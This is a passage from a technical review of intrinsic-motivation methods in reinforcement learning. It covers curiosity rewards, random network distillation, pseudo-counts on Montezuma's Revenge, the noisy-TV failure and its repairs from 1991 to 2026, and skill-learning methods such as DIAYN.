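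When a curious agent played Pong against the game's built-in opponent, its score levelled off while its games kept getting longer. Burda and colleagues took this to mean that the agent was maximising the number of bounces instead of trying to win. In the two-player version, curious agents controlled both paddles, so the score meant nothing, and the rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the emulator, the program that imitates the old games console, could handle. The emulator then started to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the controls.

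The most impressive result was in Super Mario Bros., where an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Like the 2017 agent, it maximised prediction error. The main changes were a more stable learning algorithm, about 100 times more training and, in the best run, 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128. A better learner with much the same kind of reward got much further, so the 2017 agent seems to have failed at the pit largely because it learned poorly.

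### Random network distillation

Three of the same researchers also worked on a simpler reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the forward model and no longer asked the agent to predict the future at all. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two networks:

1. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each image into a list of numbers.
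2. The predictor network receives the same image and tries to produce the same list. It trains on the images that the agent encounters.
3. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the two lists:

r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f(s) is the target's output and f̂(s) is the predictor's. The target's outputs have no meaning, but the predictor's error in copying them can serve as a measure of novelty. A neural network usually makes smaller errors on images that resemble its training examples, so the predictor copies the target well in familiar places and badly in unfamiliar ones.

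Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent for events it failed to foresee, while RND bases the reward on the image itself, regardless of how the agent came to see it. RND's prediction task also has exactly one correct answer for each image, which makes it less vulnerable to randomness in the environment.

The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every possible image, including images the agent has never seen, and the reward would then disappear everywhere. Ordinary training didn't produce this perfect copy when Burda and colleagues tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new pictures of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so it remained a rough guide to how often the predictor had been trained on similar pictures.

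### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers wanted such a measure largely because of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground temple full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms. The player scores points only for rare events such as picking up a key or opening a door, and even perfect play can take hundreds of steps between rewards. A random agent picks up the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million.

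The best-known early progress came from Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, who added a novelty bonus to the score. Counting visits is no use when an agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and looked at how much that probability rose after the model had seen the screen once more. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is

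N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model just counts screens and has seen this one twice in 100. Then ρ is 2/100, ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives 2, the true count. A model that generalises will also give a small count to a new screen that looks like an old one. The bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N̂, so it shrinks as a screen becomes familiar. With this bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms, whereas most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

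Burda and colleagues then ran RND on the same game without the score. The agents explored more when their return included rewards from after game over than when it stopped there. If the return stops at game over, an agent that risks its life on a difficult jump into a new room can lose all its future rewards, so it becomes too cautious. When the return continued, the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21.

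They also earned points, though they had no access to the score. In four of five runs, the best game reached 6,700 points. The average human score was 4,753, but comparing an agent's best game with a human average favors the agent. Keys open doors and doors lead to new rooms, so some of the actions that earn points also lead the agent to something new.

The average score rose for a while and then fell. Once an agent had picked up the same key many times, doing it again was no longer novel, so its reward no longer encouraged it. The room counts cover the whole of training, so the agent that found 21 rooms may not have been able to visit them all in one game, or to return to a particular one when asked.

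Combining RND with the score helped the agent hold on to such skills. The best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed near dangerous objects, which Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, went in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. They suggested that these interactions are hard to achieve and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which would keep their novelty reward high. The behaviour does not help the agent finish the game, but it suggests what an agent with both rewards may do when the score no longer guides it.

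The agents also seldom saved enough keys for the end of the level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. To have keys left at the end, a player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. RND gave the agents a reason to try an unfamiliar object in front of them, but too little reason to save a key for a door they would reach much later.

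### Did the game designers lay the trail?

If Burda and colleagues are right that game designers lead players from one new challenge to the next, curious agents should score well in games where players see new things on the way to earning points, and badly in games where points come from something else.

The data of Matusch and colleagues allow a rough check. They recorded the average task reward per step for agents with different rewards, over 100 million frames of training:

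| Reward during training | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Curiosity module | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Score | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| RND and score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

Each agent had only one training run with each reward, so small differences mean little, but several of these are large. In Breakout, both agents without the score earned more points than the agent trained on the score alone. In Seaquest, they did about as well as random play. Both results fit the explanation. Seaquest's player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines that appear at random, and brings divers to the surface. Success mostly means repeating these few actions, and a reward that fades with familiarity gives an agent little reason to repeat them.

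In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent trained without the score scored hundreds of times more than random play, while the agent with the curiosity module scored nothing. Even if the game's designers laid a trail of new experiences, an agent needed the right kind of intrinsic reward, and a learner able to use it, to follow the trail. An RND agent also rewarded for the score earned about 20 times as many points as the one trained without it.

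The explanation also combines several different causes. Mario's levels introduce new enemies and obstacles in sequence, and Pathak and colleagues had already pointed out that the designers arranged them so that people could learn gradually. Breakout has only a wall of bricks, and its variety comes from the rules of the game. Many games also send a player who dies back to a familiar opening, which by itself gives a curious agent a reason to survive, however well the rest of the game is designed.

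Curious agents also learned recognisable behaviour without a sequence of challenges. In one of the physics tasks, Burda and colleagues gave the agent a paddle and two balls, and it learned to hit the balls when they came near. The environment contained little else, so hitting a ball may have been one of the few ways to cause anything surprising. In the other task, a simulated four-legged body with eight joints developed a movement that looked like walking. It could go in any direction, so the usual measure of progress along a track didn't apply, and the evidence is a video.

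None of these experiments tested the explanation by changing a game's layout while keeping its rules. The closest test is Lehman and Stanley's maze, where novelty search nearly always failed once they opened the outer wall. This supports the idea that much of the success came from the environment. Curiosity can produce behaviour that people value when surprising things and valuable things are in the same places, as they often are in a good game.

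### Were the bonuses responsible?

By 2019, many researchers were adding intrinsic rewards to the score in order to set records in Montezuma's Revenge. They often changed the learning algorithm and the amount of training as well, so it was hard to tell which change had helped. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tried to separate them. They used one strong learning algorithm, called Rainbow, for every agent, gave each agent 200 million frames of training, and changed only the bonus. Each agent received

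r = score reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets the size of the bonus. They compared these agents with one that explored by a very simple rule, known as ε-greedy. It normally takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

The bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where pseudo-counts and the newer RND both reached about 5,000 points. But in five of six games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar they did significantly worse. Researchers had originally classified these games as hard because an older learning algorithm failed at them; with a stronger algorithm, random actions were often enough.

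*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), a fuller version of the study, covered 60 games. The bonuses helped in a few games and hurt by roughly as much in others. After 50 million frames, for example, one pseudo-count bonus had raised the score in Seaquest from about 4,900 to 19,200 but lowered it in Robotank from 62 to 5. Bonuses that did well in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the full set of games.

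Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was then common, which might have made them too strong for other games. But when they tuned two of the bonuses again on five different games, the overall result was much the same. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, except that RND continued to improve in Montezuma's Revenge. They suggested that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare event without repeating it.

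The comparison was not entirely fair to RND. The 2019 study used RND's reward without the original paper's other techniques, such as estimating the returns from the score and from novelty separately, which had contributed a good deal to its success. The original agents had also trained for nearly two billion frames. Every agent in these comparisons received the score, so the results don't show what an agent does without it. They do undermine the idea that success in Montezuma's Revenge proved these rewards to be generally useful, but they apply only to the bonuses of the time. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) describes a curiosity method that outperformed both RND and the curiosity module in the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

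### Did the agents play like people?

A low score might not matter if a curious agent behaved like a person exploring a game for fun. The strongest evidence that curious agents behave this way comes from Matusch and colleagues, who found that the entropy of an agent's visual input correlated at 0.89 with its similarity to human players, but only at 0.54 with task reward. They recommended intrinsic objectives over task rewards for building agents that behave like people.

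Their measure of similarity is very coarse, however. It is the overlap between the images that the agent and the person saw, each reduced to 8 by 8 pixels and four levels of brightness. An image counts once, whether a player saw it for a single frame or for an hour, and the order of the images doesn't matter.

The measure also depends heavily on how much each side plays. If the human players saw 250,000 distinct images and an agent saw 5 million, their similarity could not exceed 5 per cent, even if the agent had seen every image the people saw. The highest figure for any agent was about 3.5 per cent, in Breakout, where random play reached 2.5 per cent. In Seaquest, random play reached 0.31 per cent, about twice the figure for the agent trained on the score, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean that an agent plays more like a person.

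The correlation of 0.89 between entropy and human similarity comes from 26 pairs of agents and environments. Four of those pairs involve an agent that did nothing, which came last on both measures in every environment. Including such an agent makes almost any two measures of activity look more closely related. When Matusch and colleagues tried a second measure of human similarity, its correlation with entropy was lower, at 0.77, and its correlation with task reward fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.26. Entropy therefore correlated more strongly than task reward with both measures of human similarity, but the gap was larger with the second.

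In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that received both RND and the score was the most similar to the human players, at 1.2 per cent. The agent with RND alone reached 0.8 per cent, and the one with the curiosity module alone reached 0.6 per cent, slightly below random play. Nobody knows what instructions the human players had, so they may well have been trying to score points too.

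## The noisy-TV failure and its repairs, 1991 to 2026

Atari games contain little true randomness, which helped the curious agents that played them. In more random environments, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck on anything it can't predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV failure, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. Schmidhuber described the problem in 1991, and researchers were still proposing repairs in 2026.

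### Why a perfect model doesn't help

Burda and colleagues start from a reward called surprisal:

r = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

Here p is the probability the agent's model gave to the state s′ that followed state s and action a. If the model is perfect, p is the true probability, and the average reward is −Σ p log₂ p, the entropy of the next state. The agent therefore keeps earning reward even after it has nothing left to learn, and it earns most where the outcome is most random.

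Suppose a television shows one of 256 equally likely pictures at each step. A perfect model gives each picture a probability of 1/256, so an agent rewarded for surprise earns 8 bits per step forever. Suppose a predictable corridor also surprises the agent by 8 bits on the first visit, but each visit halves the surprise. The corridor's rewards of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on never total more than 16 bits, which the television passes on the third step. With a discount rate of 0.99, watching the television forever has a return of 800 bits.

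Most curious agents use squared error instead of surprisal, and the result is much the same. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time.

Learning progress removes this reward. In the corridor, the agent earns the fall in surprise, which is 4 bits, then 2, then 1, and so on. In front of the television, the expected surprise is 8 bits both before and after the model updates, so the reward is 0. The agent may earn a little at first, while its model learns how often each picture appears, but only until the model can no longer improve.

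### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues didn't observe the failure in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the furthest room. An agent with only that reward didn't find the room in any trial. An agent that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

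They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although in some long runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently. But these agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the television, unlike agents trained on curiosity alone.

The remote control defeats the noisy-TV defence in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, which keeps the image features that help to identify the agent's action. When the agent changes the picture by pressing a button, the change helps to identify which button it pressed, so training encourages the module to keep features of the screen.

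The unmodified Atari game Bank Heist contains a similar trap. The player drives around a maze robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues describe a curious agent in an earlier gameplay video that kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. The agent could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. A curious agent they trained themselves first explored the maze, then fell into the same loop.

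### Things that only look random

A prediction can fail even when nothing in the environment is random. An earlier version of the same research, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divides the expected squared error into three parts:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that even a perfect model would make. Bias is systematic error, for example from a model too simple for the pattern. Variance is the error that comes from having seen too few examples. A curious agent should look for variance, because more experience reduces it, but the agent observes only the total error.

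A regular pattern can look like noise to a weak model, as an encrypted message does to anyone without the key. Missing information has the same effect. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that becomes distracted by another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The second robot may be following a simple plan that the first can't see.

Forgetting also produces false surprises. If a model loses what it learned about a room, its errors there rise again, and the agent earns a second reward for going back. Ignoring the source of the errors is sensible when they come from true noise, but when they come from forgetting, the agent needs a better memory. In the other two cases, it may need a better model or another sensor.

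### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 repair added a "confidence module" that learned to predict the size of the world model's error in each situation. After every observation, the program trained both the model and the module, and the reward was the resulting change in the module's estimate. Static gives the agent no lasting reward because the module predicts a large error both before and after the update.

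Schmidhuber also hoped that the reward would put learning in a sensible order. An agent would first practise whatever it could improve at quickly, and move on to harder things once it stopped improving at the easy ones. The 1991 experiment, with its 100 states, was too simple to show much of this.

Researchers at Sony's laboratory in Paris later tried the idea on a physical robot, using a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007, *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*). The robot tracked how quickly its prediction errors were falling in different kinds of situation, and favoured those where they were falling fastest. It therefore avoided both what it could already predict and what it could not learn to predict.

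*The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, describes a robot whose activities became more complex over time, although nobody had programmed a sequence of stages. The playground contained ordinary objects and others that could communicate. The robot first concentrated on activities that involved no communication. It then discovered that it could learn from some kinds of interaction and ended up interested in exchanging sounds, even though it had no specific drive to communicate.

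The robot's own learning produced the order of its activities, which is a more interesting outcome than getting past a television. But the researchers had put a communicating object within its reach and given it a way to make sounds. A robot with the same reward in an empty room could not have gone through the same stages.

Learning progress is also hard to measure with large neural networks, which is partly why Pathak and colleagues kept using prediction error. A network that learns from images changes very little with each update, so the improvement from one update is small compared with the ordinary variation in the network's errors.

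### A question with one right answer

Random network distillation (RND) rewards the agent for a predictor's errors in copying the output of a fixed random network, which is always the same for a given image. Burda and colleagues argued that this removes randomness as a source of error. It also removes errors caused by a model that is too simple, because the researchers can choose a predictor able to represent the fixed network.

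The argument works for the television with 256 pictures, because the predictor can learn the correct output for each of them, after which the reward falls towards 0. It doesn't work for a screen of static, which almost never shows the same picture twice. Each picture still has one correct output, but there is always another picture whose output the predictor hasn't learned.

Later experiments confirmed the weakness. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, put an agent in a three-dimensional maze where it had to find a red box. At any step, it could watch white noise on a television instead of moving. They compared the RND reward in seven selected situations, two showing noise, three showing ordinary walls and two showing the box. The reward was highest for the noise.

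Le and colleagues tried to repair this with a memory of past surprises. Their agent earned a reward only if the memory failed to reconstruct the current pattern of errors, so familiar kinds of surprise counted for less. This raised RND's task score by about 25 per cent and reduced the time spent watching television, but noise still brought the highest reward of the seven situations. The repaired agent scored about 0.90, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no intrinsic reward, so most of the improvement came from reversing the drop in score that curiosity had caused.

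RND's behavior also depends on its input. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested it on a grid where half the cells showed a new random picture on every visit. When the input was the agent's position, RND avoided the trap because there were only 900 positions to become familiar with. When the input was the picture, which is usually all an agent with a camera has, the agent was drawn to the noisy half and its world model ended up about three times as inaccurate.

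### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but removed the part that their agent expected to be noise. Their model makes two predictions for each pixel, its average value and its variance. The reward is

r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η × (sum of the predicted variances)

where μ̂ is the predicted image and η sets how much of the noise to subtract. For a pixel that is black or white with equal probability, a well-trained model predicts an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.

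The training objective discourages the model from predicting a high variance everywhere. It divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds a penalty that grows with the variance, so predicting a high variance lowers the loss only where the errors are large.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method in Space Invaders and Super Mario Bros. with the intrinsic reward alone. They added an action that replaced the next game image with random photographs. Their agent did better than all the others when this action was available, including agents trained with RND and the curiosity module. Without the action, the RND and curiosity agents did better. The new agent had to predict raw pixels, and its main advantage was that it ignored the photographs.

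The comparison also covered ensemble disagreement, an earlier method that trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. In principle, the models should all learn to predict the average of the noise and then agree. This worked in a small grid world but not in the two games. The models may need very many examples before they agree about such varied pictures.

Noise subtraction has a setting, λ, that controls how readily the model attributes errors to noise. In the small grid world, with the television present, the agent found 92 new states when λ was 0.1 but only 5 when it was 1. Choosing λ well is difficult without knowing in advance how noisy the environment is. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the noise estimates may be unreliable in situations unlike the training data. A curious agent is supposed to seek out such situations, and it needs the correction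 most there.

### Learning progress returns

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, went back to rewarding improvement, with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. It works in a cycle:

1. The agent's model predicts the next image, and the agent records the size of the error.
2. At regular intervals, the program updates the model. It also trains a second network, the error model, on the errors that the previous version of the model made.
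3. For each new step, the reward is the error that the error model expects from the previous version, minus the actual error of the current version. Both are on a logarithmic scale.

If the previous version of the model typically had an error of 0.4 in some situation and the current version has an error of 0.2, the reward is log 0.4 − log 0.2 = log 2, or about 0.69. When the agent is watching static, both versions have about the same error, so the average reward is close to 0. The program could have kept a copy of the old model and compared the two directly, but Hou and colleagues preferred an expected error because a single comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something.

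The first test of the reward used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward approached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave the random pairs a higher reward, which would have drawn an agent to them. An agent may waste much of its early experience this way before its noise estimates become accurate.

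The exploration results show a cost as well as a benefit. In one test, an underpowered car had to move around a valley, and an extra action froze the car and produced random observations. Hou and colleagues measured the percentage of the possible combinations of position and speed that each agent reached:

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
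| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Curiosity module | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The curiosity module was among the best methods in the quiet version and the worst in the noisy one. Noise reduced exploration the least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but two other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely across only five runs.

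Hou and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. It reached 1,434 of them when one wall flickered at random and 1,340 when an idle action brought up random photographs, the best results in both noisy versions. They also ran it on six Atari games, and it had the best score in four. On Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

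The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Hou and colleagues proved that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters. This rules out a tiny reward for a large gain, but not a large reward for a small gain. The proof also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false in a maze where only one wall flickers.

### Learning where the errors will stop falling

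Bhaskara and Wang's method compares the model's current error with the error that will remain after training. They originally aimed to reward total improvement on everything the agent had visited, rather than just the latest observation, because training a neural network on one thing can make it worse at others.

Calculating this directly would mean retesting the model on its entire history at every step. But most of the terms cancel when added up over training. If the errors on one transition are 9, 7, 4 and 3, the improvements are 2, 3 and 1, and their sum is simply 9 − 3. If future rewards count in full, each visit therefore contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training:

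r = current error − expected final error

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains after each update of the world model. It soon predicts a large error for static, and the reward disappears. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning to the static, which gives the critic more examples and corrects the estimate.

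Bhaskara and Wang tested this on their 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started at the border and took 35,000 steps. Afterwards, they measured the average error of its world model on the left half, where lower is better:

| Intrinsic reward | Final error |
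|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on position | 2.22 |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the noisy half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. The agent with the learned critic spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement.

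Surprisingly, rewarding the fall in error did worse than moving at random. One likely reason is that this version measured the error on the same picture before and after training on it. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, and the pixel is white. If training moves the prediction to 0.51, the error on that picture falls from 0.50 to 0.49. When a black pixel follows, the prediction moves back, and the error falls again. The agent earns a small reward each time, though its model has learned nothing. Schmidhuber's original design used a learned estimate of reliability instead of this direct comparison, so the result doesn't show that the 1991 method was worse than random search.

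The visit-count reward doesn't depend on the pictures, so noise can't have attracted the agent, yet the agent's final error was more than twice that of random movement. The algorithm that learned the policy probably caused some of the differences in the table. Random movement was also a strong baseline in a small grid without obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in a larger environment.

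The critic learns from the errors the model still makes, so it may also misclassify early errors as permanent when a pattern takes a long time to learn. Bhaskara and Wang consider it an advantage that their reward directs the agent to what its particular model can learn in practice. This is efficient for an agent with limited capacity, but a weak model can make the agent avoid things that a better model would have learned.

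### Walking in circles

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) studies forgetting, using detailed three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Nothing in these buildings moves, so agents have no noise to watch. Even so, agents trained with the standard curiosity module failed completely, spinning on the spot or getting stuck against walls and furniture.

The paper attributes this to two kinds of missing memory. A world model without a lasting record of a building makes errors again when the agent returns to a room, and these errors produce a false reward for novelty. An agent that can't remember its route also has no good way to choose an unexplored door over the one it just came through.

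The repair has a part for each problem. During training, the program builds a three-dimensional reconstruction of the building from everything the agent has seen, and rewards the agent when a new view differs enough from the reconstruction. The agent receives a long history of camera images and actions. It learned to look for doorways, follow corridors and return to earlier junctions. When the researchers limited the reconstruction to the last 64 images, the agent wandered without going far. Shortening the agent's own history also reduced exploration.

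After 256 steps in buildings it had never visited, the full agent had seen 56.5 per cent of the reachable surfaces, compared with 52.7 per cent for the best rival, which built explicit maps and used a depth sensor. After 1,024 steps the two were almost equal, at 74.9 and 74.6 per cent. The full agent needed only a camera during these tests, but its training had required exact camera positions and depth measurements.

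This method would probably be vulnerable to a real television. It blurs each image before comparing it with the reconstruction, which would remove much of the fine noise, but a screen that kept changing channel would still look different every time. The paper suggests that video models that predict the effects of actions could eventually replace the static reconstruction. For now, these models also have memory problems. One recent model produced an entirely different scene after a full turn on the spot.

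### What a repaired agent does instead

Each of these repairs removes or weakens a source of reward that teaches the agent nothing, which leaves the agent more time for everything else. In Bank Heist, a game that awards points for robbing banks, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent discovered that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks. It used the extra time to drive around the maze undisturbed in extremely long games. The agent explored the maze well in four of the five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth. Its behavior in those four runs is useful for mapping the maze but not for scoring points.

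Le and colleagues repaired curiosity rewards by adding a memory of past surprises, but whether this made curiosity worthwhile depended on which reward they repaired. They tested agents on a task that required crossing a room with deadly lava. The average score was 0.78 without any intrinsic reward and 0.25 with RND, because the curious agents were drawn to dangerous places that were hard to predict. Adding the memory raised RND's score to 0.71, still no better than using no intrinsic reward. Combined with the curiosity module, the same memory raised the score to 0.85.

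Even a perfect repair would only direct the agent to things it can learn, whether or not they are useful. If the television showed pages from an old telephone directory instead of static, the agent's predictions would improve with every page it memorised, and it could earn a reward for learning progress until it knew the whole book. The learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid raises the same problem, although neighbouring cells show shifted versions of each other's patterns, so the model can apply what it learns about one cell to the next. The patterns make learning easy for the experimenters to measure, but the agent would earn the same reward if they were useless.

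## 2016 to 2026: learning many skills without a reward

A curious agent has a single policy, which keeps changing as its surroundings become familiar. The agents that played Montezuma's Revenge without the score learned to earn points, then earned fewer once the actions that earned them were no longer novel. Since 2016, researchers have also trained agents to keep a set of behaviours, called skills. They give the policy an extra input, called a code, and train it to behave differently for each code. A person or another program can later select a skill by supplying its code.

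Defining what makes skills different is difficult without listing the behaviours in advance. Most methods treat two skills as different if an observer can tell from the resulting states which code the agent was following. The agent then maximises the mutual information between codes and states, which amounts to empowerment with whole behaviours in place of single actions.

### Variational Intrinsic Control

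*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) distinguished behaviours by where they end. Suppose an agent chooses its behaviour by picking one of three codes. If the first code always leads to one place and the other two both lead to another, the agent has only two distinct options. To vary its behaviour as much as possible, it should pick the first code half the time and either of the others the rest of the time.

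In their method, the agent starts in state s₀, chooses a code z with probability p(z | s₀), and acts until it stops in a final state s_f. A second network, q, looks at the start and the end and guesses the code. The reward is

r = log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀)

The agent also learns the probabilities p, known as the prior, by choosing a code more often if it earned a high reward.

Earlier neural-network estimates of empowerment assumed that the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. A skill can react to what happens along the way, which makes a large difference in an unpredictable environment. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms where the agent was pushed about at random, an agent that committed to 25 actions could reliably reach about 5 different states, while one that could see its position could reliably reach about 46.

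This kind of reward also copes well with noise. In another test, the agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, but it couldn't control the handwriting, which changed each time. There were 100 possible pairs of digits, and the agent's measured control was equivalent to reaching 99.5 states. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could have kept earning reward from the unpredictable handwriting.

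These results came from a second version of the method, which had no separate codes. The version with codes worked in small grids but failed with neural networks unless Gregor and colleagues alternately froze the reward and the policy. It also discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, q has not yet learned which code leads there and probably predicts the wrong one, so the agent earns a low reward and has a reason not to return. Curiosity has the opposite effect because it gives the highest rewards for unfamiliar places.

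### Diversity Is All You Need

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, presented a method, known as DIAYN, that worked on much more complicated bodies. It repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a code z at random, for example one of 50 equally likely codes, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy chooses each action from the current state and the code.
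3. A network called the discriminator looks at each state the agent reaches and gives every code a probability, q(z | s).
4. The program trains the discriminator to guess the code better, and trains the policy to increase the reward r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

With 50 codes, p(z) is 1/50. If the discriminator gives every code the same probability, the right one also gets 1/50, and the reward is 0. If it gives the right code a probability of 1/2, the reward is ln 25, or 3.22 nats. If it gives the right code a probability of 1, the reward reaches its maximum of ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

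The reward comes from the definition of mutual information:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)]

Here E means the average over the codes the program draws and the states the agent visits. The program can't calculate p(z | s), the true probability of each code given the state, so it uses the discriminator's estimate instead. That can only lower the average. Suppose that an agent in a certain state is following code 1 three times out of four and code 2 otherwise. A discriminator that gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average log probability of −0.56. If it says 0.5 and 0.5, the average is −0.69, and if it says 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −0.65. No estimate beats the true probabilities, so

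I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

The right-hand side is the average DIAYN reward. Training the discriminator brings this average closer to the mutual information, and training the policy raises it. The two networks therefore cooperate, unlike Schmidhuber's 1990 pair, in which the controller was rewarded for the model's errors.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting randomly, with a small weight of 0.1. To remain recognisable while acting somewhat randomly, a skill has to keep away from the states that other skills visit, so this term should push the skills apart.

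The term −log p(z) is the same for every code, but it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can leave it out for tasks where finishing quickly is desirable. Including or omitting a constant can therefore give the agent information about the task, as Burda and colleagues found with the end-of-episode signal.

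### Why the codes stay equally likely

DIAYN keeps the probabilities of the codes fixed. When Eysenbach and colleagues had it learn them instead, as Variational Intrinsic Control does, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold. This number is e raised to the entropy of the codes, so 50 equally likely codes count as 50. Codes that already produced recognisable behaviour came up more often and got more practice, which left the others little chance to improve.

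This experiment tested one feature of the older method inside a newer program. Gregor and colleagues had already pointed out that the prior could stay fixed, and they kept it fixed in their first grid world, with 30 codes. A fixed prior is the same in every state, so an agent in a dead end draws from the same 50 codes as one in an open field. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) objects that this defeats the original purpose of learning what an agent can do from where it is.

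### Running, backflips and falling over

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three simulated bodies that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. The two-legged half-cheetah, which can move only forwards or backwards, learned skills that included running in both directions at various speeds, doing backflips and falling over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. The four-legged ant, which can move in any direction, learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but not in a straight line.

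They then scored each skill by the usual measure for that body, which rewards running forward. Some half-cheetah and hopper skills did well. Some hopper skills earned at least 1,000 points by hopping or standing for the whole episode, while algorithms trained on the score reach 1,000 to 3,000. Others fell over immediately and earned less than 100.

The ant's score includes points for surviving and a penalty for effort, so an untrained ant that does nothing earns about 1,000. None of the learned skills earned more. The skill reward does not favour moving in a straight line over moving in a curve that the discriminator recognises equally well.

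Eysenbach and colleagues set one task in which the ant had to visit the corners of a four-metre square in order, and a second policy chose which skill to use for each stretch of 100 steps. DIAYN did better when the discriminator was given only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that the skills had to differ in where the ant went rather than in how it held its legs. This restriction is a mild form of supervision, because the researchers chose position as the feature that matters. No other experiment in the paper used it, but later researchers often relied on a similar one.

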